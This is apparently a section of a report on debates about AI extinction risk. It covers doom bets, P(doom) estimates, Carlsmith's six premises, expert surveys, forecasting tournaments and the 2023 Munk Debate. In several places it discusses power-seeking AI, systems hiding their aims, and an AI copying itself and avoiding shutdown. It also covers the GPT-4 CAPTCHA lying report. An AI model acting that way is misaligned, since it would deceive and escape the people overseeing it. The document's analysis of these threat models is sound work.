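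At least one risk advocate, Christiano, wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. Anyone who held that position throughout 2022 would have made a lot of money as rates rose, for reasons that had little to do with AI. A profit or loss on the trade would therefore have been weak evidence for or against his views.

Investors who are right may still run out of money before prices move their way. Professional investors' clients withdraw money after losses, which discourages trades that could take twenty years to pay off. Prices can also move sharply before then. According to Cowen, the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, though he didn't see this as a particularly worrying sign for AI.

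Investors have also been slow to react to large dangers. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of its value in under five weeks as the coronavirus spread. Chow and his co-authors instead cite a case from 1954 in which share prices revealed a secret. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while those of companies producing other radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly concluded from the prices that the bomb contained lithium, which was still secret. But investors in lithium could expect to profit within months from what they knew or guessed, and nobody has a comparable reason to investigate extinction.

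Low interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect AI to transform or end the world soon. Whether investors are right depends on what they know. They probably understand better than AI researchers how fast businesses adopt new technology, so their caution supports the economists who expect slow growth. But they have no such advantage in judging whether training gives an AI hidden aims.

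### Bets that the optimist pays first

An ordinary bet on extinction is worthless to a pessimist, because nobody would be left to pay the winnings. The optimist therefore has to pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and announced it as soon as he had sent the money (Caplan, 2017).

Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under human control to destroy the world.

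Caplan in effect lent Yudkowsky $100, and he regards this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 in thirteen years. If we ignore interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50 percent. Even then, he would do better with a bank loan at a real rate below 5.5 percent, because he wouldn't have to repay that after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky also had another motive. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

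Caplan says that for years nobody else took up his offer. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he reports that Greg Colbourn finally did, accepting $250 in return for paying back $500, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn made a larger prepaid bet with a donor to animal charities who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the donor sent him €10,000, and the bet runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought the chance of doom was about 90 percent if AI reached human level. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and wrote in the comments that only a significant sum would show how serious he was.

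These bets are evidence of sincerity, but they can never produce a fair record of who was right, because optimists can win repeatedly and nobody would be left to record a pessimist's win. Survival until 2030 would be strong evidence against a near-certain forecast of extinction by then, but it would be unsurprising if the forecast had been 10 percent.

Bets on economic growth avoid this problem. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, they need at least a 20 percent chance of winning to break even, and somewhat more if money would matter less to them in a country growing that fast.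 The bet tests only the first of Yglesias's two claims.

Caplan's $5,000 bet with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, which runs to the end of 2044, comes closer to testing both. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse, so Caplan calls it a bet on feast or famine in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The bet still can't cover extinction, because Caplan has to be alive to judge who won.

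## Whether the probability of extinction can be estimated

Bets can't settle who is right about extinction, so interviewers ask people how likely they think it is. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, P(doom), the term for this probability, began as an inside joke among Rationalists in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023. The term reached television audiences in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. CBS News put his figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about P(doom) were increasing.

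Some well-known estimates are ranges. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) cites Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, said his moved between 5 and 50 percent.

### What the number refers to

Hubinger was unusually specific about the outcome and the date, but within days writers were misreporting the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then gives the date as 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same mistake in its headline. The earlier date may come from Jacob Coxon. In a post that Zeteo reproduces, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 is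 only about 4 percent.

The outcome being estimated also varies. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kokotajlo, who expects people to lose control but not necessarily to die, could give a high probability for that question and a much lower one for Hubinger's.

People who give a P(doom) seldom say what they assume about efforts to reduce the risk. A P(doom) of 30 percent might mean 30 percent if nobody does anything more about safety, or 30 percent after allowing for everything people will probably do. A reader of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a comparison with asteroids, where astronomers can estimate the risk if everyone ignores the asteroid, then work out how much a mission to deflect it would help. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it,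 and companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.

Yudkowsky also dislikes the term "p(doom)". In an exchange recorded in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he wants people to argue about the underlying factual questions and guess at an overall probability only at the very end. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had himself encouraged the habit of quoting p(doom) with a 2022 post that described humanity's prospects in terms of odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number.

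### Feelings dressed up as numbers

Tim Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, thinks P(doom) is a poor way to start a serious conversation. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he quotes Hinton calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" and then admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them.

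This shows that a number is not enough, though the planners would have needed some estimate of demand whichever machines they decided to make.

Pinker ridicules Alexander's estimates, which run from one in five to one in three, by pointing out that they imply extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Unlike people estimating extinction, bettors on Rubio can study polls and past elections, and they will know the result within two years.

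Narayanan and Kapoor develop this complaint most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to them. They see three ways to justify one.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does with similar drivers. But no past event resembles extinction by AI, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases someone picks, as Alexander's comparisons with inventions and displaced species show. A forecaster can also use a theory. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and they can calculate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments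 will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on neither past cases nor a theory.

The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably, using a standard scoring rule, that the first was better. If they answered the same questions, their identical answers would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than any human forecaster will ever make.

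A good record of forecasting elections and wars can't show whether someone's 1 percent estimate for extinction is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates tend to be too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. They add that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to report the upper end of their range. The scoring argument is weaker, because someone who thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally plausible should report the average, about 5 percent, which is also the right figure to act on.

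### Deciding without a number

The usual defence of estimating P(doom) is that anyone who makes a decision about AI assumes some probability of extinction, whether or not they say so. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction but require giving up one thousandth of everything people stand to lose. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, and the assumption is harder for voters to notice if the government gives no figure.

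Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if forecasts of the risk are as unreliable as they say. The same question applies to Cowen's argument that uncertainty is a reason to go ahead with AI development.

Alexander has long argued that people who refuse to use numbers end up using vaguer words for the same thing. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, showed how vague such words can be when she called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower, take this as a sign that the numbers are a poor way to communicate. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have discovered how much her use of the word differed from theirs.

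Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Under this approach, governments don't need a precise estimate to adopt cheap measures such as better monitoring. But the approach can't settle whether to ban superintelligence, because a ban would be a terrible mistake if the chance of extinction were one in a million and might be essential if it were one in three. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

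### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. To show how he reached his estimate, he divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

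| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
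| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the last premise, Carlsmith allowed a small chance that a world run by AIs would still be a good one. His estimate covers only this one route, so it leaves out people who use AI as a weapon and anything that happens after 2070. It includes loss of control as well as extinction, so a figure for extinction alone would need another step.

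People argue most about the third and fifth premises. If both are 80 percent instead of 40, the total rises to 21 percent. If both are 10 percent, it falls to 0.3 percent. Reasonable people might make either guess, yet the totals differ by a factor of more than sixty with the other four premises unchanged. The first premise matters less. After the mathematical results of 2026, 65 percent by 2070 looks far too low, but raising it to 95 percent increases the total only to 7.5 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

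Reviewers of his report disagreed even more widely. Soares put the risk at 77 percent or higher, Kokotajlo put it at 65 percent, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at less than one in a million.

Soares and Yudkowsky think this method produces estimates that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his standard example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be well above half, but people find it hard to imagine already knowing that he cleared them. People are also reluctant to assign anything a probability as high as 97 percent, and a list of steps can leave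 out other routes to the same result.

Carlsmith acknowledged this danger. Breaking a question into parts can also push an answer up. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people gave a higher total probability to death from natural causes when asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Someone who lists ten ways AI might kill everyone may inflate the risk just as Silver deflated Trump's chances. A pessimist can also reverse Carlsmith's method by listing six things that must all go right for people to survive. If each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 26 percent.

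In both cases, multiplying gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. The comparison shows that the choice of question can easily change the probabilities people write down. Carlsmith's chain is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it, because a critic has to say which of the six numbers is wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying many experts should at least remove the quirks of individuals. AI Impacts has polled researchers repeatedly since 2016, with 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 1,580 in a later round. In 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six leading venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

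When AI Impacts asked a general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts asked a different, randomly chosen group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. An outcome can't be likelier from one particular cause than from all causes combined, so the wording alone doubled the typical answer.

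Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unworried researchers hadn't bothered to open the survey, but AI Impacts had offered payment and revealed little about its contents in advance. Non-response could change the result a great deal without making it negligible, since the mean would still be above 2 percent if everyone who ignored the invitation had answered zero. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* repeated the complaint about distraction from present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the survey's poor reputation among critics to misunderstandings.

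Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI and found little concern about an existential threat. The two surveys asked different questions, and their results are compatible. A researcher who estimates a 5 percent chance of extinction may still think first of misinformation when asked about worries.

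Publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on extinction risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments.

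Who chooses to take part affects the estimates even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI Impacts' figures with answers from people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 percent. The organisers had also added to the question the condition that AI development go on "unimpeded".

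The most recent survey news is about policy. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey published that autumn wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. One of its organisers was the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had earlier identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. Over several months they made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

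In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds. One later complained that the tournament's website didn't suit detailed argument, and that many of the worried forecasters knew machine learning only superficially.

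Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because training in forecasting has usually led to better predictions than knowledge of a subject. But the superforecasters' record on AI turned out to be poor. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

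Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so anyone who relied on their 0.38 percent estimate because of their forecasting record has less reason to trust it. This doesn't show that the experts' 3 percent estimate is right, because the experts also underestimated progress, and predicting what AI can do is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a finding that members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their answers probably vary less, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

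Tetlock's newest project uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. They also forecast much smaller losses, such as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, so that people can check the forecasts against what happens. Astronomers reason similarly from small asteroids to large ones, but asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, while an AI that was hiding its aims might cause very few small disasters before a large one.

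### Eight weeks of argument

Tournament participants had dozens of questions to consider, so they might have disagreed about AI only because they hadn't discussed it for long enough. In 2023 the institute tested this with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, questioned outside experts and looked for where they differed. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

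The worried group's median went from 25 percent to 20. The sceptics' went from 0.10 percent to 0.12.

By the end, each group understood the other's arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain much of the gap. Their estimates for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30 percent and the worried group at about 40. The sceptics mostly expected change to be slow and wanted strong evidence before predicting something unprecedented by 2100. The worried group thought that building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough to need strong evidence of safety.

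Events may not settle the disagreement between the two groups soon. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change both groups' minds. The best question they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

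The institute chose people with strong views, so the result doesn't show that everyone is so hard to persuade. That choice also makes an average of the two groups' estimates nearly meaningless, because it doesn't describe what either group believes. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5 percent.

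Some policies make sense whichever group is right. With about eight billion people alive, even the sceptics' 0.12 percent amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of spending on safety research and outside testing. The case for a worldwide ban, however, depends heavily on whether the risk is one in five or one in eight hundred.

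## Which objections recur in debates, and how the two sides talk past each other

The forecasters in that experiment had eight weeks to work out where they disagreed. Podcast guests get an hour or two, and speakers in a staged debate get a few minutes at a time. The same objections therefore keep coming up, and people often move on before anyone has answered them.

### A count of eight exchanges

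The table is a tally made for this report. It covers Russ Roberts's EconTalk interviews with Yudkowsky, Cowen and Mowshowitz; Patel's interview with Yudkowsky; the Munk Debate; Oren Cass's interview with Yudkowsky and Soares; the written dispute between Pinker and Alexander; and Claire Lehmann's interview with Jerry Kaplan. An objection counts only if a transcript, a quotation or a description of the exchange shows somebody pressing it, so each total is a minimum.

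| Objection | Exchanges | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has shown how it would happen, or the story is far-fetched | Roberts–Yudkowsky, Roberts–Cowen, Roberts–Mowshowitz, Munk, Pinker–Alexander, Lehmann–Kaplan | 6 |
| AI would have no reason to harm people | Patel–Yudkowsky, Roberts–Mowshowitz, Munk, Pinker–Alexander | 4 |
| Engineers, safeguards or institutions would cope | Munk, Cass, Pinker–Alexander | 3 |
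| The remedies would cost too much wealth or freedom | Roberts–Cowen, Munk, Cass | 3 |
| More intelligence brings less power than people assume | Roberts–Mowshowitz, Pinker–Alexander | 2 |
| It is too early to worry or to act | Patel–Yudkowsky, Munk | 2 |
| The subject distracts from present problems | Munk, Lehmann–Kaplan | 2 |
| The fear comes from hype or science fiction | Munk, Lehmann–Kaplan | 2 |

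Roberts hosted three of the eight exchanges, and the most common objection came up in all three. In the other five, the top two objections are tied at three each. Some remarks could go in more than one row. For example, when Kaplan dismissed the idea of a machine revolt in his interview with Lehmann, he was objecting to both the story and the motive, but his remark appears only in the first row of the tally.

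The demand for a story is hard to satisfy. If risk advocates describe a particular plot, such as Yudkowsky's microscopic diamond machines, listeners attack its details. If they say only that a cleverer machine would find a way, they seem to be asking for faith. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who used apes and sloths to answer Cowen's demand for a model, avoids a plot when he has little time. He says that companies are on course to build something like a new intelligent species, that nobody can reliably check whether it means well, and that there may eventually be billions of these AIs with robot bodies. He argues only that by then extinction should be "on the table as a possibility". This is easier to defend than a plot, but many sceptics would dispute the assumption that there will be billions of AIs with robot bodies.

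Published catalogues list more objections than the table does. In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, surveyed scepticism about that risk and sorted the objections into groups, including priorities, technical feasibility, safety work and ethics. His survey has counterparts to most rows of the table. It also covers views that seldom come up in interviews, such as the idea that a superintelligence would be benevolent because it was intelligent, or that people should let the smarter beings win. It doesn't measure how common the objections are.

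In early 2022, Vael Gates came closer to measuring that by interviewing 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates put the main steps of the argument to them and recorded their replies. Those who disagreed often said that normal development would solve alignment, that testing would catch problems, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed objective. These replies belong in the third row of the table, well below the demand for a story. The method may explain the difference, because the researchers had just heard the argument step by step and could object to a step, whereas a podcast host often asks for the argument first and runs out of time to dispute it.

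### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts.

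Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. First, an AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match human goals and kill people as a by-product, much as loggers have driven forest species extinct. Second, somebody like an American mass shooter might order an obedient superintelligence to kill as many people as possible. Third, companies, armies and countries run by AI might outcompete those run by people, until humans were neither in control nor needed. Tegmark considered this last route the most obvious but thought people discussed it remarkably little.

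Bengio put more weight on misuse. He thought it almost certain that once AIs smarter than people were easy to obtain, somebody would give one harmful instructions, on purpose or by mistake. He also appealed to instrumental convergence, saying that a machine trying to preserve itself would need to control the people around it. He had changed his mind only in the previous few months, because just adding computing power and data had produced such large advances. He didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, but said he would worry even if it were twenty years away, because people had done so little about climate change in several decades.

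LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that worrying in 2023 about how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. He argued that people would build such systems gradually and could stop if they proved too dangerous, as they had with nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s. He also said that if criminals had powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI.

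He also conceded to Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if enlarging them produced human-level intelligence, which he didn't believe would happen. He expected them to disappear within five years, by mid-2028, and to be replaced by systems that people could control better. He had a design in mind, but said, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." His confidence that AI would be safe therefore depended on this prediction, and if it is wrong, his own argument gives people a reason to worry.

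Mitchell had opposed a similar motion in 2021, against Stuart Russell, on an episode of The Munk Debates (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). In 2023 she mainly argued that AI systems have no desires, and that people imagine minds in them because the systems use human language. She cited a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines, and had lied to the worker. When she looked into it, she found that a person had suggested using a hired worker, guided the model with prompts and typed everything in. The only route to extinction she found at all plausible was the deliberate misuse of AI, and she thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would get in the way.

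LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but disagreed about a lot. He expected machines to match people eventually, while she didn't expect this in the foreseeable future. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the risk advocate Karl von Wendt speculates that her flat dismissal helped LeCun by making him look like the moderate on stage. A vote for their side doesn't show which of their arguments, if either, the voter believed.

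### What the vote measured

At the start, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. The number of replies is unknown.

Reports of the result differ. The video shows support falling six points to 61 percent. The organisers' later tally was 64 to 36, and Munk Debates gives the swing as three points. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives it as four. Both of the last two figures could be right because of rounding. For example, a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are three points apart.

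A news item from Munk Debates (2023) mistakenly says that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. Three points was the net swing, the difference between the shares of the audience that moved in each direction. If 13 percent had turned against the motion and 10 percent had turned in favour, the swing would also have been three points, though 23 percent of the audience would have changed sides.

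The scoring rule also favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters. Suppose the speakers persuaded nobody, but 9 percent of each camp switched at random because they were already unsure. The larger camp would lose about six points and gain about three, so its support would fall from 67 percent to 64, which was the official result. Email replies add more uncertainty. If 500 people had answered, for example, chance could easily have moved the second figure by three or four points, even if those who replied were typical of the audience.

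So the vote is no evidence that the sceptics had better arguments, and hardly any that they were more persuasive. It also doesn't show that the risk advocates did well, since they had a majority before the debate began. Viewers' impressions mostly matched their expectations. Von Wendt thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments but came across as convincing. A sceptical commenter under his post thought the pair made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, but still moved somewhat closer to Bengio's view.

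### Different questions, one motion

*Munk Debate on AI* quotes two remarks that show how little the motion separated the teams. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun said that the risk was negligible. He compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. A risk of that size is above zero but small enough for most people to ignore, so both claims can be true.

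The speakers also used different definitions of the threat. Griffiths defined an existential risk as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover, while Mitchell talked about something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". Tegmark's scenario, in which companies and governments hand decisions to machines, fits Griffiths's wider definition long before anyone dies, so evidence that AI can't kill everybody wouldn't refute it.

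Probability estimates also caused confusion. Von Wendt's summary at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to correct him, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

Byrnes, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark about the risk, found five confusions in the debate and blamed both sides for most of them. One was about whether to take future safety work for granted. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the risk so that the problem would get solved. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. An outsider can reasonably say that fires seldom spread, but the fire chief has to treat them as a constant danger, because the fire service's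 work keeps them from spreading. Bengio made a similar point on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions meant accepting that there was a problem.

The speakers also drifted into arguing about when human-level AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentions neither. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to it, but still thinks AI could kill everyone. He points out that astronomers who found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would call it an existential threat without hesitation. He was annoyed with Bengio for seeming to suggest that only people who expected superhuman AI within twenty years needed to worry.

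All four speakers and the moderator slipped from asking whether the risk existed to asking what governments should do about it. Byrnes separates the two questions. He was very worried about AI but weakly opposed to the proposed ban on large training runs, just as he thinks alcoholism is a serious problem but opposes Prohibition. The questions are harder to separate than he suggests, because anyone who predicts that engineers will make AI safe is partly predicting which precautions companies and governments will take. The word "threat" also suggests a need for a response, so an audience member may reasonably wonder what a yes vote will be used to justify.

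Mitchell changed the subject again when she called talk of extinction a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this assumes the motion is false. He argues that the risk would deserve no attention if the chance of extinction within fifty years were nearly zero, but he believes it is over 10 percent, which would justify attention even if other problems got somewhat less.

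He also complained that both teams chose arguments partly for the feelings they conveyed. He thought this was a bad way to find the truth, even if it was a good way to win a debate.

Much the same happens outside the Munk Debate. Cass asked Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about safeguards and the costs of stopping, so a listener could finish the interview with a firm opinion about a ban but none about whether training gives an AI hidden aims. Pinker and Alexander, by contrast, argue fiercely about the risk but are fairly close on policy.

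### The dial of progress

Five days after the Munk Debate, Roberts recorded an interview with Mowshowitz for EconTalk (2023). Mowshowitz separated extinction from what he called mundane risks, such as lost jobs and fake videos. He was optimistic about the mundane risks and said his views on them were much like those of Cowen and Andreessen. He thought there was a substantial risk that an AI would quickly surpass people and kill them, but he worried more that people would solve that problem and then lose control anyway, because businesses run by AIs would work better without human involvement.

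Roberts pressed Mowshowitz with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner, however clever, can run a society, because much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads and emerges only as they act and trade. Mowshowitz agreed about human planners, but said the danger didn't require a single planner. He said many AIs could each manage a small part of the economy better than a person could, and could deal with one another much as people do in markets.

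Roberts then said that the worriers had failed to explain how the disaster would happen, and that they needed to show both that an AI could destroy people and that it would want to. He had read the argument that people have no qualms about mice because people are so much smarter, but he pointed out that there are still a lot of mice. Mowshowitz answered that mice survive because people can't get rid of them at an acceptable price, and predicted that New York would wipe out its rats if it could.

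The episode was mainly about his essay "The Dial of Progress", which tries to explain why Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considers highly intelligent and well-meaning, had published arguments about AI that he found "bizarrely poor". His theory is that many people picture a single dial for society, with growth and new technology at one end and stagnation and regulation at the other, and hear every public statement as a push toward one end. Someone who wants more housing and nuclear power but tighter controls on the most advanced AI can't get that position across, because listeners notice only the call for controls. A supporter of progress who privately sees some danger in AI may keep quiet about it, for fear of helping people who oppose other kinds of progress.

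Roberts replied that Cowen and Andreessen might believe their arguments, and that the arguments might be good. He also compared Mowshowitz's theory to Andreessen's description of people worried about AI as something like an apocalyptic cult, though he thought Mowshowitz was less disrespectful. Both Mowshowitz and Andreessen explain an opponent's view by something other than the reasons the opponent gives. The theory isn't needed in Cowen's case, since he says openly that he fears what governments would do with new powers over AI.

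The theory works better as an account of how audiences listen. It explains why Byrnes has to insist that he can fear AI and still oppose a ban, and why the Munk speakers kept ending up discussing policy. It fits some later critics badly. If views on AI fell along a single dial, Karpf and Newport, who are hostile to the AI companies, should welcome warnings about extinction as a reason to slow the industry down, but they reject those warnings.

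### Whether to debate on a stage

Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate partly because he thinks such events reward dominance over truth. Byrnes's account of the Munk Debate gives this view some support, since he describes four brilliant scientists arguing less clearly on stage than they could have. As part of his advice to his own side after the debate, von Wendt suggested pairing a moderate speaker with a more extreme one, such as Bengio with Yudkowsky, so that the moderate would seem more reasonable. This tactic might well work, but the audience wouldn't learn anything about AI from it.

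A debate opponent has more reason to challenge a weak point than a host, who may let it pass out of politeness or for lack of time. Roberts apologised to his listeners for not pushing back harder on Andreessen's remark about a cult. Tegmark got LeCun to compare the risk with an asteroid and then to put a number on the comparison, which showed the audience how confident LeCun was. Mitchell declined to give a number, which was also informative.

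Mistakes are easier to correct in writing. Bengio could correct von Wendt's table in a sentence, and anyone who reads the table now sees the right figure. A debater who mishears a number on stage may argue from it for the next five minutes. But writers can also ignore the question they find hardest. The exchange between Pinker and Alexander also took two months, and few people who would watch a debate will read all of it.

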